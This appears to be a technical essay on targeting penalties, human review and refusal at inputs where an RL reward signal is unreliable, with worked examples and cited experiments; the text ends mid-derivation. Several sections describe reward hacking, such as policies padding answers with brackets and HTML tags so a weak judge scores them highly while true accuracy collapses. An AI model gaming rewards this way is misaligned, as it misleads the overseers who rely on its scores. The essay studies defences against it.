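# Applying penalties, human review and refusal only where the reward signal is unreliable

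## Unreliable rewards and three ways of being cautious

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score usually approximates something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helped the person who asked for it, and in some situations it is badly wrong. Developers guard against this by penalising the system for unfamiliar behaviour, passing its outputs to a better judge, or having it decline to act. All of these precautions have drawbacks. A developer can apply them everywhere, or only on inputs where the score looks untrustworthy. The case for the targeted approach depends on where rewards go wrong and how well anyone can identify those inputs.

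### Learned rewards

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action in a given situation. It usually assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. A reward is a number that rates the action. In a video game, the score already provides this number, but nobody can write down a formula for "a good answer", so developers fit one to people's judgements.

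Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. A large collection of such pairs is preference data, and a reward model is a model trained to predict the choices in it. Usually it is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

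$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either one. If the scores differ by 2, it predicts that about 88% of people would pick the higher-scoring response. These predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. A high score therefore doesn't show that it is based on much data.

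The proxy reward is the score that training uses, and the true reward is the quality that score should measure. Proxies include reward models, automatic checks against a known answer, and language models prompted to act as judges.

A reward model has evidence only about responses like those people compared, and it extrapolates to all others. This becomes a problem during training because people judged the starting model's outputs, and after some thousands of updates the policy writes differently. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the problem in a small example with one situation, actions that are points on a plane, and a true reward that is a known, bumpy surface. They fitted a small reward model to samples from the starting policy and then trained the policy on it. At first the reward model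 ranked pairs of the policy's actions well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose for a while and then dropped. Collecting more comparisons of the old responses may not help. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the old responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited comparisons.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the mismatch a reward-model generalization gap. For example, if people in the data tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then becomes verbose.

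The decay is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four older models, froze it, and trained a different small model against it. The paper checked all 25,600 training samples against an answer key, and the judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. The run lasted only 100 steps, though, and such failures can take longer to appear.

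### Reward hacking and the standard remedy

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example using grade-school maths problems. The judge, a small language model, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the test problems before training and 1.9% after training with no safeguard. The policies trained without a safeguard in these experiments learned to write excess brackets and new HTML tags, and the judge gave those responses high scores.

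The usual defence keeps the policy near a reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. In place of the expected reward alone, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each one than the reference does. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy makes common what the reference seldom produced. The weight $\beta$ sets the price. For each prompt the best policy under this objective has a closed form:

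$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the formula with a toy example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt: a good one with true quality 0.9, a middling one with 0.6 and a poor one with 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the poor one 2% of the time. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, and the poor answer has so much of that feature that it gets the highest proxy reward. The proxy would still look reliable when checked on ordinary samples, because the good answer outscores the middling one and the poor one rarely appears.

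Training then multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The poor answer starts out 24.5 times rarer than the good one, so it overtakes the good one when $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$ exceeds 24.5, where the gap is the difference between their proxy rewards. This happens when $\beta$ is below about 0.31 of the gap. A larger $\beta$ keeps the poor answer rare, but it also keeps the policy close to an even split between the good answer and the middling one. The proxy ranked those two correctly, so a policy that followed it more closely would have chosen better between them.

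The weakness of a uniform penalty is that it does not control the direction in which a policy moves. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of faulty automatic checkers, the KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves, because it does not depend on which answers are correct. *Controllable AI* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty limits drift but does not repair a reward that is out of date or open to exploitation.

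In the maths experiments with the weak judge, the KL penalty raised the larger policy's final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that compares the final answer with the known solution, the same kind of penalty lowered the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter policy from 52.1% to 44.2%, averaged over three training runs. The larger policy lost only half a point. The experiments used small models and one set of problems, and a different safeguard, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, beat the KL penalty in all four comparisons. Still, the pattern fits recent practice, as several language-model projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a rule can check the answer.

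### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem in a purer form. The system learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to see what happens. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment, where the data are the histories of real patients and the treatments their physicians chose. Letting a half-trained policy experiment on patients would be unacceptable.

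Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. They train it towards a target that contains another of its own estimates,

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ the recorded next state, $a'$ the action the current policy would take there, and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. The dataset supplies everything in the target except $a'$, and $a'$ may be an action that nobody ever took in that state.

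Suppose three treatments are each worth 10 for a given kind of patient. The records hold hundreds of cases of the first and almost none of the others, and the estimates come out as 10, 6 and 14. The errors average to zero, but the policy picks the highest estimate. The 14 therefore enters the target for the previous state, and the policy learns to steer patients towards a treatment that is no better than the others. The estimate of 6 does no comparable harm because the policy does not choose that treatment. This selection biases the targets upward. *SMAC* (2026) describes how the inflated targets then reinforce the choice of the overvalued actions. A system that could try the treatment would see an ordinary result and lower its estimate, but an offline system has only the existing records and cannot make that correction.

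Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the policy's real performance first improves and then falls sharply as training continues. Enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the fall, so they distinguish it from ordinary overfitting. The important factor is data coverage, or how well the data represent the states and actions the policy will encounter. Even an enormous dataset can contain almost nothing about the actions the policy is shifting toward. The reward estimates for those actions can therefore be wrong even when every recorded reward is correct.

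### Penalty, review and refusal

In both settings, conservatism means any measure that gives up some expected reward to limit the harm from errors in the reward signal. It comes in three forms.

A penalty lowers the score of suspect behaviour during training. One example is the KL penalty. Another, which Liu and colleagues describe, replaces the learned reward $\hat r(x,y)$ with $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ measures how uncertain the reward estimate is and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Penalties take little compute, but they also prevent some improvement, because good behaviour can be unfamiliar too. Levine and colleagues give the example of data from someone acting entirely at random. Every action is well covered and learning ought to go well, yet a KL penalty towards that behaviour forces the new policy to stay partly random.

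Review means getting a second, better judgement of an output from a person or a stronger model, which takes money and time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions with a cheap language model as judge, and also graded them with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. They could afford the stronger judge only every 20 training steps. Its checks were useful because the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined until the run ended at step 600. Human labels are even scarcer. Ackermann and colleagues name new human comparisons as one way to keep a reward model accurate, but do not pursue it because it is expensive and slow. A reviewer can also be wrong, and Yang and colleagues do not treat their stronger judge's scores as the truth.

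Refusal means that the system gives no answer, stops, or hands the task back. It doesn't require a better judge to be available at the time. However, the user loses everything the system would have got right, and that loss can be serious when the question is urgent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested refusing only in unfamiliar territory, by detecting inputs unlike the training data and deferring to a human operator on those.

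A pharmacist faces the same choice. Calling the prescribing doctor about every prescription would catch many mistakes, but customers would wait too long. In practice, the pharmacist calls when a dose is far outside the usual range or the handwriting is illegible, and fills the rest after a routine check. The rule that decides, case by case, whether extra caution applies is called a gate, and the cases it selects are called flagged. A gate can be used with any of the three measures, so the pharmacist might call the doctor, dispense only a few days' supply, or decline to fill a flagged prescription. Every gate also fails in a characteristic way, and the pharmacist's would miss a neatly written prescription for a normal dose of the wrong drug.

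Most gates for reward signals rely on some estimate of uncertainty, which can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty would go away with more data, like uncertainty about the value of a treatment that hardly appears in the records. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement, as when two people want different things from the same answer, and would remain however much data one collected. Training most readily exploits reward errors that come from epistemic uncertainty. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that unfamiliar actions carry more epistemic uncertainty and tend to introduce larger errors into the value estimates.

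If developers can apply only a limited amount of caution, a conservatism budget, a gate lets them concentrate it where the reward signal is weakest and leave the policy free to improve where the signal is sound. The maths experiments suggest that both can help considerably. The worry is an error that the gate misses, such as a faulty prescription that looks fine. Such an error meets less resistance than it would under a uniform safeguard, and training may well exploit it if that is the easiest way to raise the proxy reward. How much do developers gain by concentrating caution, and what happens on the inputs left alone?

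## What a conservatism budget is and how it can be divided

A conservatism budget is the total amount of caution a developer can apply. For penalties, it is the average amount subtracted from the reward; for reviews, the number of outputs a better judge can check; and for refusals, the share of inputs the system may turn away. There is no natural way to convert reviewers' hours into refused questions, but dividing any one of these budgets among inputs is the same mathematical problem.

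### Equal marginal benefit

Let $c(x)$ be the caution spent on input $x$ and $L(x,c)$ the expected loss that remains after spending it. With an average budget of $B$ per input, the developer wants to

$$\min_{c(x)\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,c(x))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]\le B.$$

Suppose one more unit of caution would avert more loss on one input than on another, equally common input. Then moving a little caution from the second input to the first lowers the total loss at no extra cost. The best division leaves no such move available, so the marginal benefit must equal a common value $\mu$ wherever the developer spends anything:

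$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}(x,c(x)) = \mu \ \text{ if } c(x)>0, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}(x,0)\le\mu \ \text{ if } c(x)=0.$$

Here $\mu$ is the loss that one more unit of budget would prevent. The rule assumes diminishing returns, meaning each further unit spent on an input helps less than the one before.

For example, suppose each doctor who reads a medical scan catches half of the errors still in its diagnosis. Difficult scans start with an error rate of 32% and easy ones with 4%. Successive readings of a difficult scan remove 16, 8, 4 and then 2 percentage points, while the first reading of an easy scan removes 2. If errors are equally serious, every difficult scan should get three readings before any easy scan gets one. After that, both kinds have an error rate of 4%, so the next reading is equally useful on either.

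In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) framed diagnosis this way, with a fixed supply of human effort to divide among cases and possibly several doctors on one case. A hard case may benefit little from extra attention, so they note that difficulty alone is a poor guide to where doctors should spend their time. On photographs of the eye used to detect damage from diabetes, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and concentrating the doctors on the rest lowered the overall rate to about 3.5%, even though the doctors were less accurate on average. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so the time doctors spent on those could do more good elsewhere.

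The same logic applies within a single piece of text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. It generates text with a strong model, but keeps that model within a total KL divergence $K$ of a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text. This budget counts permitted deviation, so a bigger budget means less caution. An equal cap on every token wastes allowance where the two models' predictions are already similar, so the method carries unspent allowance forward. It also reduces the starting allowance if the prompt looks memorised. In the paper's tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, carrying the allowance forward gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either a fixed cap or granting the whole allowance at once. The lump sum probably did worse because copying tends to happen early in a passage,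 where it leaves the strong model unrestrained.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a similar rule for the responses to one prompt. They let an imaginary adversary change the proxy scores by a total of $\delta$ and look for the policy with the least regret in the worst case. That policy divides probability so that the score minus $\delta$ times the probability is the same for every response it picks, and it never picks a response that scores below this common level. If three responses score 5, 4 and 2 and $\delta$ is 2, the level is 3.5, and the policy picks the first response 75% of the time, the second 25% of the time and the third never. With $\delta=8$ the level falls to 1 and the split becomes 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

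In a language-model experiment, this method peaked at 1.43 on a reward that training did not use, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, the training algorithm it modifies. The more familiar kind of pessimism, which maximises reward under the worst plausible scores, peaked at 0.79. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that applying caution in the wrong places can give worse results than applying none.

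### Ranking cases for review

Nobody can usefully carry out a third of a review. When a measure is all or nothing, $c(x)$ is 0 or 1, and the marginal rule becomes a ranking. The benefit of intervening on input $x$ is

$$b(x) = p(x)\,h(x)\,f(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability of an error, $h$ the stake, or harm if the error stands, and $f$ the chance that the intervention corrects it. If every intervention has the same cost, the best gate flags the inputs with the largest $b(x)$ until the budget runs out.

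The product assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, drop that assumption. They study a cheap classifier that can pass inputs to an expensive one, with a cap on the share it passes on. The cap is equivalent to a price per transfer, and the best rule transfers an input when

$$P(\text{second model right}\mid x)-P(\text{first model right}\mid x) > \text{price}.$$

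The difference reflects both the errors the second model fixes and the new ones it introduces. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) relates such constrained problems to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on choosing the best statistical test when the rate of false alarms is limited.

In practice, many systems rank inputs by uncertainty alone. This is safe only if $h$ and $f$ are the same for every input or vary in a way that leaves the order unchanged. The uncertainty score may also fail to track $p$, the probability of error. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that even ranking by the first model's true chance of being right, which is optimal if the second model is equally reliable on all inputs, can fail if the second model is a specialist, because the hardest inputs may lie outside its speciality. It can also fail when the correct labels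 are noisy, which is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. An input with a nearly random label looks very uncertain and uses up a review, but no reviewer can do much better than chance on it.

Stakes change the picture just as much. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simple condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review pays when the probability that the software is right falls below

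$$1 - \text{error rate after review} - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

If 5% of reviewed entries are still wrong and a review costs \$2, an entry whose error would cost \$100 deserves review below 93% confidence. The cutoff falls to 75% if the error would cost \$10, and review is never worthwhile if it would cost \$2. A single confidence threshold for all entries would therefore send some to review unnecessarily and miss others that deserve it. This derivation is theoretical, and a firm would have to estimate the cost of a review, the cost of each error and the share of entries still wrong after review.

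*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. One queue ranked answers by risk alone, and the other by the product of risk, fixability and impact, divided by the cost of a review. The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately corrupted, and allowed 144 reviews. Both queues caught almost as many wrong answers as 144 reviews could. However, the risk-only queue contained about 43 errors that could be corrected mechanically from the source material, while the other contained about 102. After repair, 88.1% of all errors remained with the risk-only queue and 71.6% with the other.

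However, when Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the second queue did worse, because many severe errors had no simple fix. It left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a claim. The fixability values were also set by hand, and raising each of the two numbers behind them by 0.2 eliminated the queue's advantage. The extra factors therefore help only if someone can estimate them reasonably well. When reviews use different amounts of the budget, sorting them by benefit per unit of budget used only approximates the best selection, because each review must fit in whole, as in the knapsack problem.

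### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and a perfect reviewer can check 100 of them. The system is confident about 900, of which 2% (18) are wrong, and uncertain about 100, of which 30% (30) are wrong. Reviewing 100 outputs at random catches 10% of the errors on average. Reviewing the uncertain group catches 30 of the 48 errors, or 62.5%, and 2% of the unreviewed outputs are still wrong.

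Now suppose each confident error causes 20 times as much loss as an uncertain one, as might happen if the system is confident about routine drug doses and unsure about the wording of its letters. The total loss is then $18\times20+30=390$ units, and the uncertain group accounts for only 30 of them.

| Where the 100 reviews go | Errors caught | Loss averted, equal stakes | Loss averted, confident errors 20 times as costly |
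|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.8 of 48 | 10% | 10% |
| Uncertain group | 30 of 48 | 62.5% | 7.7% |
| Confident group | 2 of 48 | 4.2% | 10.3% |

Targeting now does worse than choosing at random, even though it catches six times as many errors. The two methods break even at a stake ratio of 15, which is the ratio of the two error rates. If the reviewer could correct only half of the errors in the uncertain group, the break-even ratio would fall to 7.5.

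Switching all the reviews to the confident group is barely better than choosing cases at random, which already sends nine-tenths of the reviews there. Reviews avert much more loss when we know which confident cases are dangerous. Suppose instead that only errors in 100 identifiable confident cases cause 100 times the usual loss. The total loss is then 246 units. Reviewing those 100 cases averts 81% of it, while reviewing the uncertain group averts 12%. A list of high-stakes topics might therefore be more useful than a better uncertainty estimate.

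### Hard, graded, fixed and quantile gates

A hard gate applies full caution when the estimated uncertainty is above a cutoff and none when it is below. It suits reviews and refusals, though two nearly identical inputs can get opposite treatment. A graded gate increases caution smoothly as the estimated uncertainty rises. It suits penalties, which developers can divide as finely as they like.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a graded gate from a worst-case argument. An adversary may shift the probable values of a response's reward downward, but pays for each departure from what the evidence supports. The resulting score is

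$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible values of $r$, and a smaller $\kappa$ means more pessimism. If those values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score is $m - v/(2\kappa)$. Take two responses with a mean of 2 and set $\kappa=0.5$. A variance of 0.1 lowers the score to 1.9, and a variance of 1 lowers it to 1. Every response pays something, but the well-understood one pays very little. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a practical version that uses an ensemble, several reward models trained for the same task. It takes their average score and applies a penalty in proportion to the variance between them. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble is simpler, but sometimes so conservative that performance suffers.

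A hard gate also needs a cutoff, which can be set in two ways. One is a fixed threshold, which flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen value, so the share flagged varies with the inputs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows how much the mix of inputs matters. In its setup, a classifier gives each case a probability $p$ of belonging to a category, and people review the cases in the middle range. If the probabilities are accurate and the reviewers make no mistakes, reviewing a case improves expected accuracy by $\min(p,1-p)$, so the best cases to review are those with $p$ nearest 0.5.

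In one simulation, reviewing 20% of cases brought F1, a combined measure of missed and false matches, to about 0.93. On scores from the company's own record-matching system, reviewing under 3% was enough for an expected F1 above 0.985, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. Muric and Minton had no correct labels to check those scores against, so the second figure depends on the scores being accurate.

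A quantile threshold flags a fixed share of each batch, such as the most uncertain 10%. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to compare ways of choosing which of 26,710 judgments to review, at budgets from 1% to 20%. It sorts the judgments by priority and picks at random among any tied at the cutoff. Ties can matter a good deal when a score takes only a few values.

Flagging a fixed share of outputs is easy to staff, but it ignores how many outputs in the batch are uncertain. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are uncertain, a quantile gate still flags 100, and 80 of those reviews go to outputs with a 2% error rate. If 400 are uncertain, the same gate passes 300 of them unchecked. It catches 30 of the 132 errors and leaves an error rate of 11.3% among the 900 unreviewed outputs. A fixed threshold would catch 120 of the 132, but only if the developer could find four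 times as many reviewers that day.

Lonkar combines a cap on the reviewed share with ceilings on the rates of critical errors. If no threshold satisfies both, the system does not qualify to run unattended, and nobody may relax the limits after seeing the test results. This seems the most sensible arrangement where errors are serious, because a bad batch triggers a stop instead of getting through. Abstention involves the same choice between a fixed cutoff and a fixed share. The review budget may also have to cover some unflagged outputs, to measure how many errors remain among them.

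### Two senses of "uniform"

Uniform caution, the alternative to all this, can mean two very different measures. One subtracts the same amount from every reward, and the other penalizes movement away from the reference policy at the same rate everywhere.

Subtracting a constant from every reward often has no effect on the best policy. A language model usually gets one reward per response, so subtracting $b$ from every reward multiplies each weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the formula for the best KL-penalised policy by $\exp(-b/\beta)$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. It cancels even if $b$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a targeted penalty that depends only on how strange the prompt looks cannot change which response the best policy prefers. To have an effect, the penalty has to differ between responses to the same prompt.

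*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in tasks with several steps, shifting every reward by the same amount leaves the best policies unchanged if all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, the shift can reverse the task. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1 point, so the agent does best by avoiding the goal. Subtracting a constant penalty at each step instead encourages the agent to finish early, whether or not that is safe. For example, a five-step route worth 10 points beats a two-step route worth 7, but after a deduction of 2 points per step, the totals are 0 and 3.

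These results concern the best policy, which training may not reach. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that adding the same constant to all action values in a state is harmless for a rule that picks the highest value, but may not be for some learning methods.

A uniform KL coefficient constrains the policy because the size of the penalty differs between responses. In the usual implementation, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each token receives its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score is added only at the end of the response. *ARES* (2025) shows that such a penalty is equivalent to a cap on divergence from the reference policy, with $\beta$ as the coefficient that enforces the cap.

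The penalty per unit of KL divergence, $\beta$, is the same for every prompt, but the policy moves further from the reference on some prompts than on others. Suppose the reference policy is evenly split between two responses to each of two prompts, and $\beta=1$. On the first prompt the proxy scores differ by 0.1, and the optimized policy chooses the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. On the second they differ by 3, and it chooses the higher-scoring response 95% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.001 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, so nearly all the movement happens where the gap in proxy scores is large.

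This division follows the equal-marginal-benefit rule, with benefit measured in proxy reward. If the proxy is about equally reliable everywhere, a uniform coefficient divides the permitted movement sensibly. If the gap of 3 is an error on an unfamiliar prompt, most of the movement goes into exploiting that error. Raising $\beta$ to 3 on that prompt alone would lower the 95% to 73% and leave the other prompt unchanged. Pessimism about the reward is a second control. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that its coefficient can differ from the one that keeps the policy near its reference, although the paper's experiments tie the two together for simplicity. Either adjustment requires knowing which large gaps are unreliable.

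## Measuring where a reward signal is unreliable

Developers don't have the true reward, so they can't directly measure the error in a proxy score. Gates therefore rely on detectors, which are quantities developers can compute without the true reward and hope will be larger where the proxy is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this hope explicit by assuming that some function of the measured uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error. The assumption holds for some kinds of error and fails for others, depending on the detector.

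### Calibration and ranking

A gate needs a detector that ranks errors, so that badly scored inputs come out above well scored ones. Calibration is a different property, and it concerns averages. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it predicts an 80% preference for one response, people do prefer that response 80% of the time. The usual summary sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ and averages the gaps:

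$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\big|.$$

Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and assigns 80% confidence to every one. Its calibration error is zero, but a gate can't use identical confidences to pick out likely errors, so 100 reviews will catch about 20 of the 200 errors. A second model also makes 200 errors. It assigns 99% confidence to 900 pairs and gets 150 wrong, and assigns 90% to the other 100 and gets 50 wrong. Its calibration error is much higher, at 18 percentage points, yet reviewing the 100 pairs with the lowest confidence catches 50 errors.

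*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a predictor that is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores its input and guesses according to the overall frequency of the labels. Calibration matters when a developer weighs the probability of an error against its cost, as in Lonkar's rule for reviewing invoices. But a gate that flags the most uncertain 10% of cases depends only on how the cases are ranked by uncertainty.

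### The offset in every score

Reward models trained on comparisons have a further problem. Their predictions depend only on gaps between scores for the same prompt, so even adding a different amount for each prompt changes nothing:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + s(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even unlimited comparisons cannot determine what constant offset a reward model's scores will have after training. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. Both predict that 88% of people would choose the first answer. Measuring uncertainty by comparing the two models' scores for that answer would show a gap of 10 points and wrongly suggest that the models disagree. Subtracting the second answer's score from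 the first's within each model removes the offset and gives a difference of 2 for both.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected response. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the average variance in scores across the ten models for each type of prompt. Ranking the types by median variance gives the same order.

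| Type of prompt | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of the accepted-minus-rejected difference | Second variance divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 0.56 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If the ten models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the score difference would be twice that of a single score. On reasoning prompts it is only about one-fiftieth that of a single score, so nearly all of the raw disagreement there comes from something the two responses share. Ordinary chat has the lowest variance in raw scores but the highest in differences, so a review queue sorted by raw variance would put chat last when it probably belongs first.

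The harm from the offsets depends on how the developer uses the variance. If the offsets are unrelated to the rest of the score, they add the same amount to the variance of every response to a prompt. With a penalty proportional to the variance, this shared amount cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. It doesn't cancel with a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. For example, if the penalty equals the standard deviation, two responses with variances of 0.1 and 1 should have penalties that differ by 0.68, but an offset with variance 4 shrinks the difference to 0.21.

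*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, handles the offset by adding $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$ to the training loss, which pushes the two scores in each pair to centre on zero. The paper calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The added term constrains the offset on training prompts, but the models' offsets may still differ on prompts very unlike those. Instead of scoring each response separately, Xu and colleagues train a model that reads both responses and outputs the difference in reward. This takes more work because four responses to a prompt make six pairs, or twelve if the model reads each pair in both orders.

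### Disagreement across an ensemble

The most common detector is the standard deviation across an ensemble. For $K$ reward models with differences $d_k = r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)$ and average $\bar d$, it is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(d_k-\bar d)^2}.$$

Training ten full models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests versions that need less. One puts 20 small output networks on top of a single frozen language model. Another trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. A third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model 20 times, each time with a random selection of its final features switched off.

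Ensembles detect errors that come from a lack of data, because models that agree on the training examples tend to extrapolate differently. They miss errors that all the members share. For example, ten reward models trained on the same data will probably all learn the same bias towards length, so their scores will agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that low disagreement is evidence of internal consistency, and that disagreement alone cannot rank errors that every judge rates highly. Output networks on one frozen model have even more in common, since none of them can use information that the frozen model discards.

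Disagreement can also fail to predict errors on unfamiliar inputs. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested it on networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 in situations like those a trained policy visits, but 0.027 in randomly generated ones. This result comes from one family of five models, but it matters because a gate is most useful in unfamiliar situations. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better overall.

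### Distance from the training data

A Bayesian last layer measures how well the training comparisons determine a new one. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top z$. Each training pair tells us something about the weights only along the direction in which its two responses differ. The method adds these directions up in a matrix,

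$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ expresses how confident we were about the weights before seeing any data. The uncertainty of a single score is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. For a comparison, $z_1-z_2$ takes the place of $z$, which again removes the offset.

Suppose the features are politeness and citation accuracy, and $\lambda=1$. In each of 99 training pairs, the responses differ by one unit of politeness and are equally accurate. The entries of $H$ are then 100 for politeness and 1 for accuracy. A new pair has an uncertainty of 0.1 if it differs by one unit of politeness and 1 if it differs by one unit of accuracy. The detector correctly flags the second comparison, since no training pair differed in accuracy.

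However, this version of $H$ doesn't contain the labels. If all 99 people chose the polite answer for a bad reason, the uncertainty would still be 0.1. The method can detect gaps in data coverage, but not systematically wrong labels or anything the features leave out. A fuller version of $H$ gives more weight to close comparisons, but *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to save computation.

A simpler approach asks how unusual a response's features $h$ are. If ordinary responses have mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

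$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

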